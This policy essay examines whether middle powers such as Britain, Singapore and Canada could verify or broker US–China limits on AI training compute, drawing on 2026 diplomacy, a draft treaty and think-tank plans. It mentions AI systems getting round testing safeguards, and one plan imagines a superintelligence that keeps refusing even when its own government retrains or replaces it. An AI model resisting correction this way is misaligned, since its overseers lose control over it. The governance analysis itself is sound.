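# Middle powers as neutral verifiers or brokers of US–China limits on AI

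## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and what a limit would require

Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the world's most capable AI systems. In 2026 the two countries' presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, met three times and discussed AI each time. So far their governments have agreed mainly to keep talking and to warn each other when something goes wrong. If they agreed to restrict some part of AI development, each would want proof that the other was complying. One proposal is that a group of other countries could supply that proof, or at least help the two sides reach a deal.

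*Middle powers* are states that have significant technical, economic or diplomatic strength but cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). They include Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore.

### A cap on computation as the working example

Developers train an AI model by running a huge body of data through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers step by step until its output improves. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and models trained with more arithmetic have generally been more capable. An *AI limit* is an agreed restriction on training, using or deploying AI. For example, the United States and China could agree that no developer in either country may use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (an illustrative figure) to train a single model, or that every new model must pass a safety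 test before release.

A data centre with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach the cap of 10²⁶ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The following month the same chips might be used only to answer customers' questions, and the building would look much the same from outside.

*Verification* is how one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping an agreement. In the example, Beijing would need good evidence that no American developer had exceeded 10²⁶, and Washington would need the same about Chinese developers. The *verifier* is whoever collects and judges that evidence. The two governments could inspect each other, or they could give the job to an international body or a third country.

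A *broker* helps rivals reach or keep a deal by hosting them, carrying messages or drafting terms, but does not judge whether anyone has complied. Singapore would be a broker if it offered a venue and a draft text for the cap, and a verifier if Singaporean engineers checked a data centre's records and reported whether the total had stayed under 10²⁶. A broker can be useful before there is any agreement, whereas a verifier can start work only once the two sides have agreed on what to verify.

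### Why a pause needs proof

Even if both governments prefer a world with the cap to one without it, both may still break the cap. Each has to choose without seeing what the other is doing, and the worst result for either is to hold back its own companies while the other's carry on. Theorists call this an assurance problem. The table below gives invented scores for one side, where higher is better.

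| | The other side keeps the cap | The other side exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| This side keeps the cap | 4 | 0 |
| This side exceeds it | 3 | 2 |

Keeping the cap is the better choice if the other side keeps it (4 against 3) and the worse one if the other side doesn't (0 against 2). So the choice depends on *p*, the probability that this side assigns to the other's compliance. Keeping the cap is worth 4*p* on average, and exceeding it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Keeping it is therefore better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to comply will break a deal it wants, and a rival that guesses this has even more reason to break the deal too.

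Verification can raise *p*, and it also makes the worst case less bad. If Beijing learned within weeks that an American developer had passed the cap, it could restart its own training before falling far behind. Changing the 0 in the table to 1.5 to reflect this lowers the confidence each side needs from two-thirds to one-third. So the proof can be imperfect if it arrives early enough to act on.

In a harsher version, a government would rather be ahead alone than have both sides show restraint, so the 3 in the table becomes a 5. Exceeding the cap is then the better choice whatever the other side does, and trust cannot change that. Verification therefore has to deter cheating. If a government that cheats expects to be caught with probability *d*, and being caught ends the deal and leaves both sides racing at 2 points each, then cheating on a compliant partner yields an expected 5 − 3*d* points.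 This is less than the 4 points for compliance when *d* is above one-third.

It is hard to tell from officials' public statements which version fits Washington and Beijing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has supported the AI talks. He has also said that American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a republished Reuters report. A government that sees its lead as protection will want a lot of proof before giving up any of it.

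### The talks from Beijing to Shenzhen

The 2026 talks began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, rare earths, beef and poultry, but does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. Guo was confirming earlier remarks by Bessent, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). The two governments had held one previous round of AI talks, in Geneva in 2024.

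Officials held the first round of the new dialogue in September. China's Commerce Ministry said it took place in the United States during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The trade setting may be why the Treasury Secretary has done so much of the explaining on the American side.

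Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Trump said on 24 September that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. China's position may have differed, since the Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), from the same day, reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs.

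The visit produced an agreement between the two governments to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold another session of the AI dialogue in November, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's own announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), lists the same two items and gives the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese state media were still using "artificial intelligence" in November.

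Little is public about how the incident channel would operate. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements leave open who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Even a well-run channel would do little to support a cap on computation, because the country where an incident happens decides whether to report it, and a developer that secretly trained a model past 10²⁶ operations would have no incident to report.

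In a speech in New York on 10 November, shortly before the third meeting, Bessent described a somewhat fuller agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, alongside the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could help if a future limit took the form of a required safety test. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as passing, which is much easier if their testers already know each other's methods.

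Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They were cordial in public, but their disputes over AI chips stayed unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It does not mention the dialogue session planned for that month. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

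The most specific result came from the American side a day later, when Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own targets in an operation that a general has ordered would break the first version but not the second. Xi's sentence about human control, in the Chinese account, fits either version and does not mention the military. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, more than a week after the meeting, that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

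Some coverage of Shenzhen went further and reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. This claim is weakly supported, and it is safest to read it as Trump's description of a conversation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) attributes it to an interview Trump gave to NBC, in which he said the two leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The phrase does not appear in Xinhua's account of the meeting or in the Reuters report on Bessent's interview, although Bessent was listing the trip's major achievements and would have had good reason to mention it.

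Trump and Xi will probably meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 leaders' summit in Miami. Reuters expects the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to be decided there.

### What a limit would still need

As the governments and news agencies have described them, these commitments are all directly between the two countries, and none includes a verification clause or a role for a third country. Associated Press' account of the Washington statements, Xinhua's announcement and the Reuters report on the military understanding mention neither verification nor third-country involvement.

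There is also very little to verify. The dialogue and the alert channel don't restrict anyone. Only the military understanding limits the use of AI, and only if the Chinese side sees it as Bessent does. It is probably harder to check than the cap on computation, which neither government has agreed to. Training a large model takes chips, electricity and weeks of machine time, all of which leave traces that an inspector could in principle examine. There is far less evidence of whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it, and that evidence sits inside military command systems, which either government would be very reluctant to open to anyone.

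The two sides would also have to agree on what counts toward the cap, such as whether further training on a finished model adds to its total, and whether a developer may use one model to generate data for the next and restart the count from zero. Each would need to know which data centres the other had, since a cap on declared sites is worth little if there are undeclared ones. Someone would have to examine the evidence without obtaining trade or military secrets. The two governments would need some idea of what to do when the evidence is ambiguous, which it often would be, because from outside a run that stops at 0.9 × 10²⁶ looks very much like one that stops at 1.1 × 10²⁶.

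Some of the people such a cap would bind have asked for help with this. On 28 July 2026, between the Beijing and Washington summits, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). A copy from the following day lists 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026) put the number at more than 1,200. Reuters reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative.

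The signatories argue that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities may then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may therefore need the option to slow down to gain time. But every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is the assurance problem as described by people who face it themselves. The signatories write that the tools for slowing down together do not exist yet, and they ask Washington to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

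The signatories asked for the means to carry out a slowdown should one become necessary, not for a slowdown itself, which is a narrower request than some of the attention it got would suggest. They addressed only Washington. They called the effort international but named neither China nor any other country as a partner, and they did not say who would do the checking. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. Of the steps the two governments have described since then, the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects comes closest to what the signatories wanted.

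## The case for middle powers as verifiers and brokers

Much of the current interest in middle powers goes back to a speech by Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) argued that the rules-based order is over and that great powers now use trade, finance and supply chains to coerce everyone else. He said that a country negotiating alone with a great power does so from weakness, and that middle powers should instead form different coalitions for different problems, an approach he called "variable geometry".

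In his one sentence on AI cooperation, Carney said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the largest cloud computing companies). He did not mention verification or any role between Washington and Beijing. A group of like-minded democracies is an odd starting point for a neutral body, because China would not be in it. But Carney also said that middle powers should hold allies and rivals to the same standards, as a verifier would have to do.

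Within weeks, other writers had applied the speech to AI safety. Franklin (2026) argued in February that the rift between the United States and its allies over Greenland gave Europe more room for a real conversation with Beijing. China had had good reason to be sceptical of British intentions on AI after Britain joined AUKUS, its 2021 defence pact with Australia and the United States. Franklin hoped that talks would produce shared procedures for AI incidents and agreed early-warning signs. Chinese agreement might then strengthen advocates of caution in the United States, though perhaps only after Trump had left office.

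This is a proposal for a broker, and it is partly out of date. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up an incident channel, apparently without a third party's help.

### Building the tools, inspecting and brokering

People who want middle powers to help with verification may mean developing the tools, carrying out the inspections or brokering the deal. The table applies each of these jobs to the cap of 10²⁶ operations.

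| Role | Work under the cap | What Washington and Beijing would have to grant | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing tools | Designing a device that records how much arithmetic a rack of chips performs | Permission to install it, once their own engineers have taken it apart | Now |
| Carrying out inspections | Sending people into American and Chinese data centres to check the records and report any breach | Access to sensitive sites, and some willingness to accept the findings | Once there is a deal |
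| Brokering | Hosting talks and drafting rules on what counts toward the cap | Willingness to take part, which either can withdraw at any time | Now |

A country can do one of these jobs without the others. British engineers could design the device, and American and Chinese inspectors could then use it on each other with no outsider present. Norway could host a negotiation whose result excludes third countries.

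Making verification devices and carrying out inspections also require different kinds of trust. Both governments can test a device for themselves, so its maker's loyalties matter less, although a flaw hidden deep in a chip is hard to find. They can't test an inspector's judgement in the same way. An inspector has to decide what to report when the evidence is ambiguous, and the side that dislikes the answer will question the inspector's neutrality.

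The best argument for an outside inspector is that the rivals fear each other's inspectors might spy. An American engineer inspecting a Chinese data centre might also look for anything useful to American companies or intelligence agencies. Engineers from a country without a leading AI developer have less use for what they see. There are many such countries, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer.

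Middle powers also have their own reasons to want a limit to hold, since a serious accident would harm them even though they had little say in the systems that caused it. If several of them inspected together, several governments would have to go along with any false report. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) recommends trusted, visible and confidential ways of checking claims to help ease an AI arms race, though it doesn't assign the job to anyone.

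The argument depends on inspectors not passing one rival's secrets to the other. Even if an inspector has no use for a Chinese secret, the inspector's government might still share it with Washington.

### Tran's theory of brokerage

In *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics sets out a more detailed, four-step theory of why rivals might turn to countries between them.

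The argument begins with the opacity of AI systems. A large model contains hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and even someone with full access to them may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. Researchers have methods for explaining an output afterwards, but different methods can give contradictory explanations of it. Companies and governments also have reasons to keep their systems closed, including speed, trade secrets and national security. Tran therefore expects the opacity to last.

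If looking inside a model can't settle whether it is acceptable, regulators have to rely on procedures such as audits, certification, documentation and incident reports. Tran compares this to the regulation of medicines. Regulators have approved drugs without fully understanding how they work, because they could rely on clinical trials and on monitoring after the drugs went on sale.

Authority then moves from the engineers who understand the technology best to whoever runs the audits and issues the certificates.

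The last step in the argument is that the United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments, which leaves an opening for countries with technical skill and close ties to both. Tran calls these countries technological swing states, after the American states that neither party can count on. They are too weak to impose rules, but they can "mediate, certify, and translate" between the two systems. Certifying is close to verifying, and mediating and translating are a broker's work, so the theory covers two of the three roles.

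### South Korea, Singapore and India

Tran illustrates the theory with three countries, each of which follows a different strategy.

South Korea has responded to the US–China rivalry by delaying and hedging. It makes more than 60% of the world's memory chips and sent over half of its chip exports to China in 2024, but relies on the United States as its main ally. American export controls, introduced in 2022 and tightened in 2023, threatened the factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. Seoul kept both the alliance and the factories by negotiating waivers that let the two companies supply their Chinese plants with American equipment without a separate licence each time. Tran interprets the waivers as a way to gain time to see how the rivalry would develop before making investments that would be hard to reverse.

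Singapore practises what Tran calls selective alignment. It works with the United States, China and the European Union on particular tasks without aligning fully with any of them. Its Model AI Governance Framework, first issued in 2019, combines international practice with local needs, and industry groups have used it as a template. Much of Southeast Asia's data passes through Singapore's undersea cables and data centres, so its audit and certification rules have influence well beyond its borders.

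India's strategy is normative intermediation, which means changing how other countries describe the problem. When it chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2023, it shifted discussion of AI from security and precaution toward development and inclusion. Tran argues that this language carried over into later negotiations. India also belongs to the Quad, a grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia, and adapts the principles agreed there for countries with fewer resources.

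These cases are decent evidence that middle powers can influence standards and win concessions. They are much weaker evidence that middle powers can verify or broker US–China limits, since in none of them does a middle power verify a commitment made by the United States or China. South Korea was bargaining for its own companies. India influenced the wording of declarations, which is part of a broker's work, but it was not settling a dispute between Washington and Beijing. Singapore comes closest to being a verifier because it has experience with audits. But its customers are mostly companies that want to do business, and their reasons for accepting a Singaporean certificate don't apply to a government that suspects its rival of cheating.

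South Korea's waivers depended on the American executive, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them. South Korean inspectors could therefore face pressure when reporting on American data centres, because their country's largest companies would need favours from Washington.

Tran acknowledges that the paper uses network theory as a way of thinking, without a formal model, and that its three cases are a selective first look. None of the cases is a country that tried to mediate and failed, so they can't show how often the strategies work.

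The reasoning also has a gap when the theory is applied to a cap on computation. Tran starts from the difficulty of explaining a model's behaviour, but an inspector can count the operations used to train a model without explaining its behaviour. The obstacle is ordinary secrecy, such as undeclared sites and confidential code. Secrecy that keeps out an American inspector may also keep out a Singaporean one. Even if two rivals can't check each other, they may not let someone else do it. Evidence that they would has to come from the record of outside inspection in other fields.

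The theory fits a required safety test better. Nobody can determine a model's safety from its internal numbers, so the result would depend heavily on who designed and ran the test. A tester that both sides accepted would therefore have real influence. The comparison with medicines is still limited, because a drug regulator can keep a product off its own market, whereas Singapore could not stop a Chinese developer from releasing a model in China.

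### Britain as a toolmaker

Tom Milton made a narrower and more practical proposal in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026). He urged the British government to develop verification technology through its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Milton runs Amodo, a research and development company in Sheffield that works on AI verification and could gain from such a programme, and he admits to "talking our own book".

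He argues mainly that the field is so small that a modest investment would make a large difference. He estimates that about 15 engineers in the world work on it full time, and that total spending so far on technical verification research aimed at international coordination is below £15 million. A £10 million project, he argues, would put Britain in the lead. He has an interest in making the gap look large, but the general picture is plausible. A year earlier, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, found that researchers had yet to examine many practical questions in any detail.

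Milton proposes that the institute begin by reviewing existing projects, including a pilot that Amodo is building in Sheffield. The pilot concerns inference, which is running a finished model to answer users' questions. The institute's experts would try to disguise training as inference to test whether the verification scheme could detect it. Telling the two apart is one of the main difficulties with a cap. The institute would also ask AI developers which tools they want first, give grants to other groups and set up its own verification team.

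Milton wants Britain to start talks among governments, developers and researchers, leading to joint international experiments in 2027. He also wants verification to be a central topic at the AI summit in Geneva that year. He proposes that Britain develop verification tools and do some related brokering, but not that British officials inspect Chinese or American data centres.

This proposal is the easiest to act on because it needs little money and no agreement between Washington and Beijing. In October the British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Milton's project would cost a twelfth of that.

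It is less clear that verification work would bring Britain the influence Milton expects. He compares it to the positions of the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies ASML and TSMC are critical to making advanced chips. These companies provide leverage because hardly anyone can copy what they do. But the United States and China would both need to examine a verification device before trusting it, and once they had taken it apart, both could probably build it. Expertise might be a longer-lasting advantage, so Milton's point that technical skill gets a country into negotiations seems sounder than his comparison with chipmakers.

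Milton is proud that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, for safety testing. The access is good evidence of skill and of American trust, but this trust may count against Britain in China. Still, both the United States and China signed the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, so Britain has brought them together on AI before.

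One answer to the problem is to involve both sides from the start. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, discusses how to research verification tools that both countries would trust. The researchers caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. A British programme with Chinese engineers would be harder to arrange than the one Milton describes, but Beijing would have less reason to suspect the result.

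### The coalition discussed in Ottawa

A meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026 is the most direct link between Carney's speech and a coalition on AI safety. Policy specialists met there to discuss the second International AI Safety Report, in which more than 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the evidence on AI risks. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported what participants said without naming them, as the meeting's rules required.

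Bengio, speaking on the record by video, said that countries like Canada had much to gain from the AI race but also much to lose, including through unsafe use or economic domination. He said Canada and its allies could keep playing a key role in making AI safer for the world. Others went further and wanted middle powers to create a new authority over AI companies, separate from both the United States and China.

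One policy adviser doubted that Canada could do much yet. If Carney called for a pause in AI development, the adviser said, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked leverage, and the Davos speech had led to little meaningful follow-up. The adviser concluded that gaining leverage would require a coalition. Another participant, back from California, said that worried staff at the leading AI companies wanted middle powers to do more because they did not trust the American government to act reliably and in good faith. That report is anonymous and second-hand. A month later, more than a thousand AI company employees published a request for help, but they addressed it to Washington.

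An authority that makes rules for AI companies differs from all three roles because it would stand apart from the two powers, whereas a verifier or broker has to stand between them. A coalition that had just imposed rules on American companies might have trouble convincing Washington that it was an impartial inspector. Plans to gain leverage through supply chains face the same difficulty. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) wants middle powers to pool their strengths in the materials, machines and skills that AI depends on, so that they can bargain collectively and resist coercion. This could get the two powers to listen to them, but it would also give both rivals a reason to see them as competitors with interests of their own.

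In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (2026), Alex Capri, who teaches at the National University of Singapore's business school, tries to combine independence with access to both sides. He wants a "reluctant coalition" of European countries, Australia, Canada and Japan to build well-staffed institutions with shared systems for evaluating AI. He also wants them to do some informal brokering, by continuing to try to draw in both powers through academic exchanges and nongovernmental groups. Capri concedes that old alliances and mistrust of Beijing mean these countries will have to work with Silicon Valley first. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes they will later pass as neutral.

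Carney may not want a coalition separate from Washington. At the G7 summit, held the same week as the Ottawa meeting, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition on AI risks. Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

### What governments have offered

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly offered to verify a limit on AI between the United States and China. The closest step is a joint appeal that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September, during the annual UN leaders' meeting. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites recent cases of capable AI systems getting round testing safeguards. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined at the launch, according to the Finnish president's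 announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

The leaders want mandatory testing of frontier AI and raise the possibility of an international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Such a body might one day carry out inspections, but its supporters have so far not volunteered to do the inspecting. They would also need both the United States and China to take part. The United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the same time, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses* (2026).

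Canada has been among the more active governments. Carney signed the appeal, and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an organisation to tackle AI safety, as The Canadian Press reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). In October Canada and Britain renewed an agreement between their AI institutes, which will exchange information on advanced models and explore coordinated testing. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) adds that the two governments will share sensitive reports through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that links them with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The partnership should make both countries better at testing models, but sharing reports through Five Eyes would worry a Chinese official deciding whether to let Canadian or British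 experts into a data centre.

The absence of an offer is only weak evidence that these governments are unwilling, because there is no limit to inspect yet and nobody has asked them. Volunteering early would also be risky, because many of the likely candidates depend on the United States for their defence and would be proposing to police its most valuable industry.

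## Three rival views: mutual inspection, siding with Washington, and pressure on both powers

Washington and Beijing might prefer to inspect each other, even if a middle power volunteered. Some writers think a middle power would waste its influence by staying neutral, while others think neither country will accept a limit until other countries force it to. Each of these views rejects an assumption behind the case for neutral verifiers.

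### Washington and Beijing inspect each other

In *party-on-party inspection*, treaty partners inspect each other, with no outside body. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, has a detailed plan that relies heavily on such inspections. Its researchers want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They write in the plan's *Summary* (2026) that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds it with present methods.

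The plan comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft treaty with commentary. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the illustrative cap of 10²⁶, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored building. It would also restrict research into better training methods, because better methods could let developers build more capable models without exceeding the limit.

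An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. They would set policy and the budget by consensus and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections and keep the chip registers. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

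Each power would also verify compliance itself, using its intelligence agencies and *national technical means* (a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence used to check a treaty partner). The technical body would have to give both powers everything it received, unfiltered, including inspection results and monitoring data. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. This rule covers every treaty member, so a Japanese company training a medium-sized model in Osaka would need permission from both inspectors.

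Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to insist on verification based on its own analysis, whereas supporters of neutral verifiers assume that two rivals who distrust each other will turn to a third party. Scher and colleagues' view is plausible. If a Singaporean team certified a Chinese data centre, Washington would still have to decide whether the Chinese operators had fooled the team or Beijing had pressured it, and would probably want its own people to look.

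Distrust may also matter less than it seems. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact can work without trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and the consequences are severe enough to deter it. Wagman, who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, proposes that the two powers agree in advance on warning signs that would lead both to slow or pause specified work. One sign might be a sharp rise in how much AI research AI does by itself. A neutral inspector might make cheating easier to detect, but an American inspector might do so too.

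MIRI's draft would still give other countries some work, but it would not make a middle power the judge of whether Washington or Beijing had complied. Those countries could gather intelligence, take part in monitoring and send what they found to the technical body. They could complain about another member, which would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council could invite selected countries to join its debates and see sensitive information, and it could later admit new members, probably ones with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes, against a state that was building superintelligence.

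The one opening for a neutral inspector is the *challenge inspection*, which any member could request if it suspected a violation. Both that member and the country under inspection would have to approve the team. The rule doesn't restrict the inspectors' nationality, so if Washington and Beijing rejected each other's candidates, they might settle on Swiss or Singaporean engineers.

The commentary also mentions a job for third countries that the draft leaves out. The two powers could move important AI infrastructure to these countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if either power left the treaty. A middle power would then guard this infrastructure and might not need to judge anyone's training records.

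The challenge inspections have a serious weakness because the Council must approve each one by consensus. China could block an inspection of a suspicious Chinese site, and the United States could block one on its own soil. A refusal would look bad, but it would leave the other side with only its own intelligence. Inspectors would also probably arrive too late to stop a banned run, though they might find evidence of it. The host would have 24 hours to let them in after the Council agreed, and a hidden data centre like the 100,000-chip one in the earlier example would pass 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours.

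An outside body that could order inspections would remove the veto, but the United States and China would first have to give it that authority. Scher and colleagues modelled their arrangement partly on nuclear treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, checked each other.

MIRI's draft is also meant for governments that have become very afraid of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that verification may leak sensitive information because they think extinction would be far worse. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Governments that wanted only a moderate cap on computation might be less willing to let a rival's engineers into their data centres. Neutral inspectors could therefore be more useful for a modest limit than for the drastic one in the draft.

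Less drastic plans also centre on the two powers. The essay described in Axios' *First look* (2026) calls for a deal among all major powers in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would advance slowly, and the transition to superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

### Middle powers side with Washington

A middle power might also have better uses for its influence than inspection. The research group Forethought has published a plan for liberal democracies that matter to AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The plan's premise is that American companies will probably build superintelligence in the United States and under its jurisdiction. The United States could then dominate the world economy and outmatch every other military, and countries without access to the technology could fall far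 behind.

For now, though, the United States is not certain to beat China and needs help from its allies, which make chips and chipmaking machines and provide diplomatic and military support. Under this plan, the allies would keep helping but demand access to the best AI in return, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces. They could give the United States reasons not to cut them off by hosting data centres, using American AI widely and investing in the companies that build it.

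Access to AI might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. An AI system that designs a better battery is worth little without factories, skilled workers and suppliers, and many of these are outside the United States. If several AI companies also compete on price, most of the gains may go to whoever owns the factories.

The allies' demand is credible only if they could turn to another supplier of frontier AI, and the only other one is China. They would therefore have to be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, which Forethought admits is far outside what governments would now consider. Later, they might also demand "kill switches" on American data centres so that they could retaliate if Washington broke its promise of access.

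As a last protection, they would ask the United States to build superintelligence that refuses to help it crush other countries. It would have to keep refusing even if American officials tried to retrain it or replace it with a more powerful system. Checking this would be extremely hard, much harder than counting the operations in a training run. Forethought compares it to predicting who would win a civil war, since inspectors would have to judge whether people and other AI systems could ever overpower the one that refused.

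This plan contradicts the idea that a middle power gains by being neutral. On Forethought's account, a middle power's influence comes from what it can give or deny to one side, and an impartial inspector would have to stop using that influence. The influence also comes from the race, because Washington would need less help against China if the two agreed on a cap and kept to it. A country following this plan might therefore have mixed feelings about a limit. Forethought does count the ability to press both powers for a slowdown among the benefits of strong middle powers, but it means a demand backed by leverage.

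Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that whether countries must choose a side depends on what the two powers think they are competing for. If they see AI mainly as a weapon, they will share it only with a trusted circle, and middle powers "must pick a patron". A country would then have to be hard to replace and able to stop secrets from leaking, as members of the Five Eyes alliance are expected to be.

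If the United States and China see AI more like oil, they will want to sell it widely, and a country with something to trade can deal with both. Leicht compares this to India, which has tried to stay on fairly friendly terms with China while tying its economy closely to the United States. The hardest case for middle powers is if the two powers follow different strategies. Washington might restrict access to its best systems while China offers slightly older ones cheaply and with few restrictions. A country that chose the Chinese systems would save money, but it could regret that if the restricted American systems turned out to be essential for defence.

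This creates a problem for neutral verification that Leicht doesn't discuss. Washington and Beijing are most likely to want a strict limit when they see AI as a dangerous weapon, which is also when he expects neutrality to be hardest. If they saw AI as less dangerous, middle powers could more easily stay on good terms with both, but there would be less demand for inspectors.

Leicht's later work doesn't make neutrality look any easier. In May 2026 he predicted in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview recorded in June, he said that middle powers should build their own frontier models together. He argued that countries without such models would face all the risks of AI and receive few of the benefits. But according to Reed (2026), who interviewed him,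 he also thinks a joint model probably won't happen. Forethought advises against trying to build one because middle powers would struggle to catch up with the United States.

A coalition that built frontier models would find it harder to act as a neutral inspector. It would need to obey the same cap. Anything its engineers learned in an American or Chinese data centre could also help its own developers, so the argument that outside inspectors have little use for what they see would no longer apply.

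Some countries have already done well by choosing a side. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites the United Arab Emirates, which gave up on full technological independence. It used its money, energy and location to gain access to advanced American models and a place in Stargate, a huge American data-centre project. A country that takes this route avoids much of the cost and delay of building its own systems. But Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that reliance on American or Chinese AI could gradually narrow a country's choices in defence, industry and science, even if it remains formally independent.

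### An international agency without China

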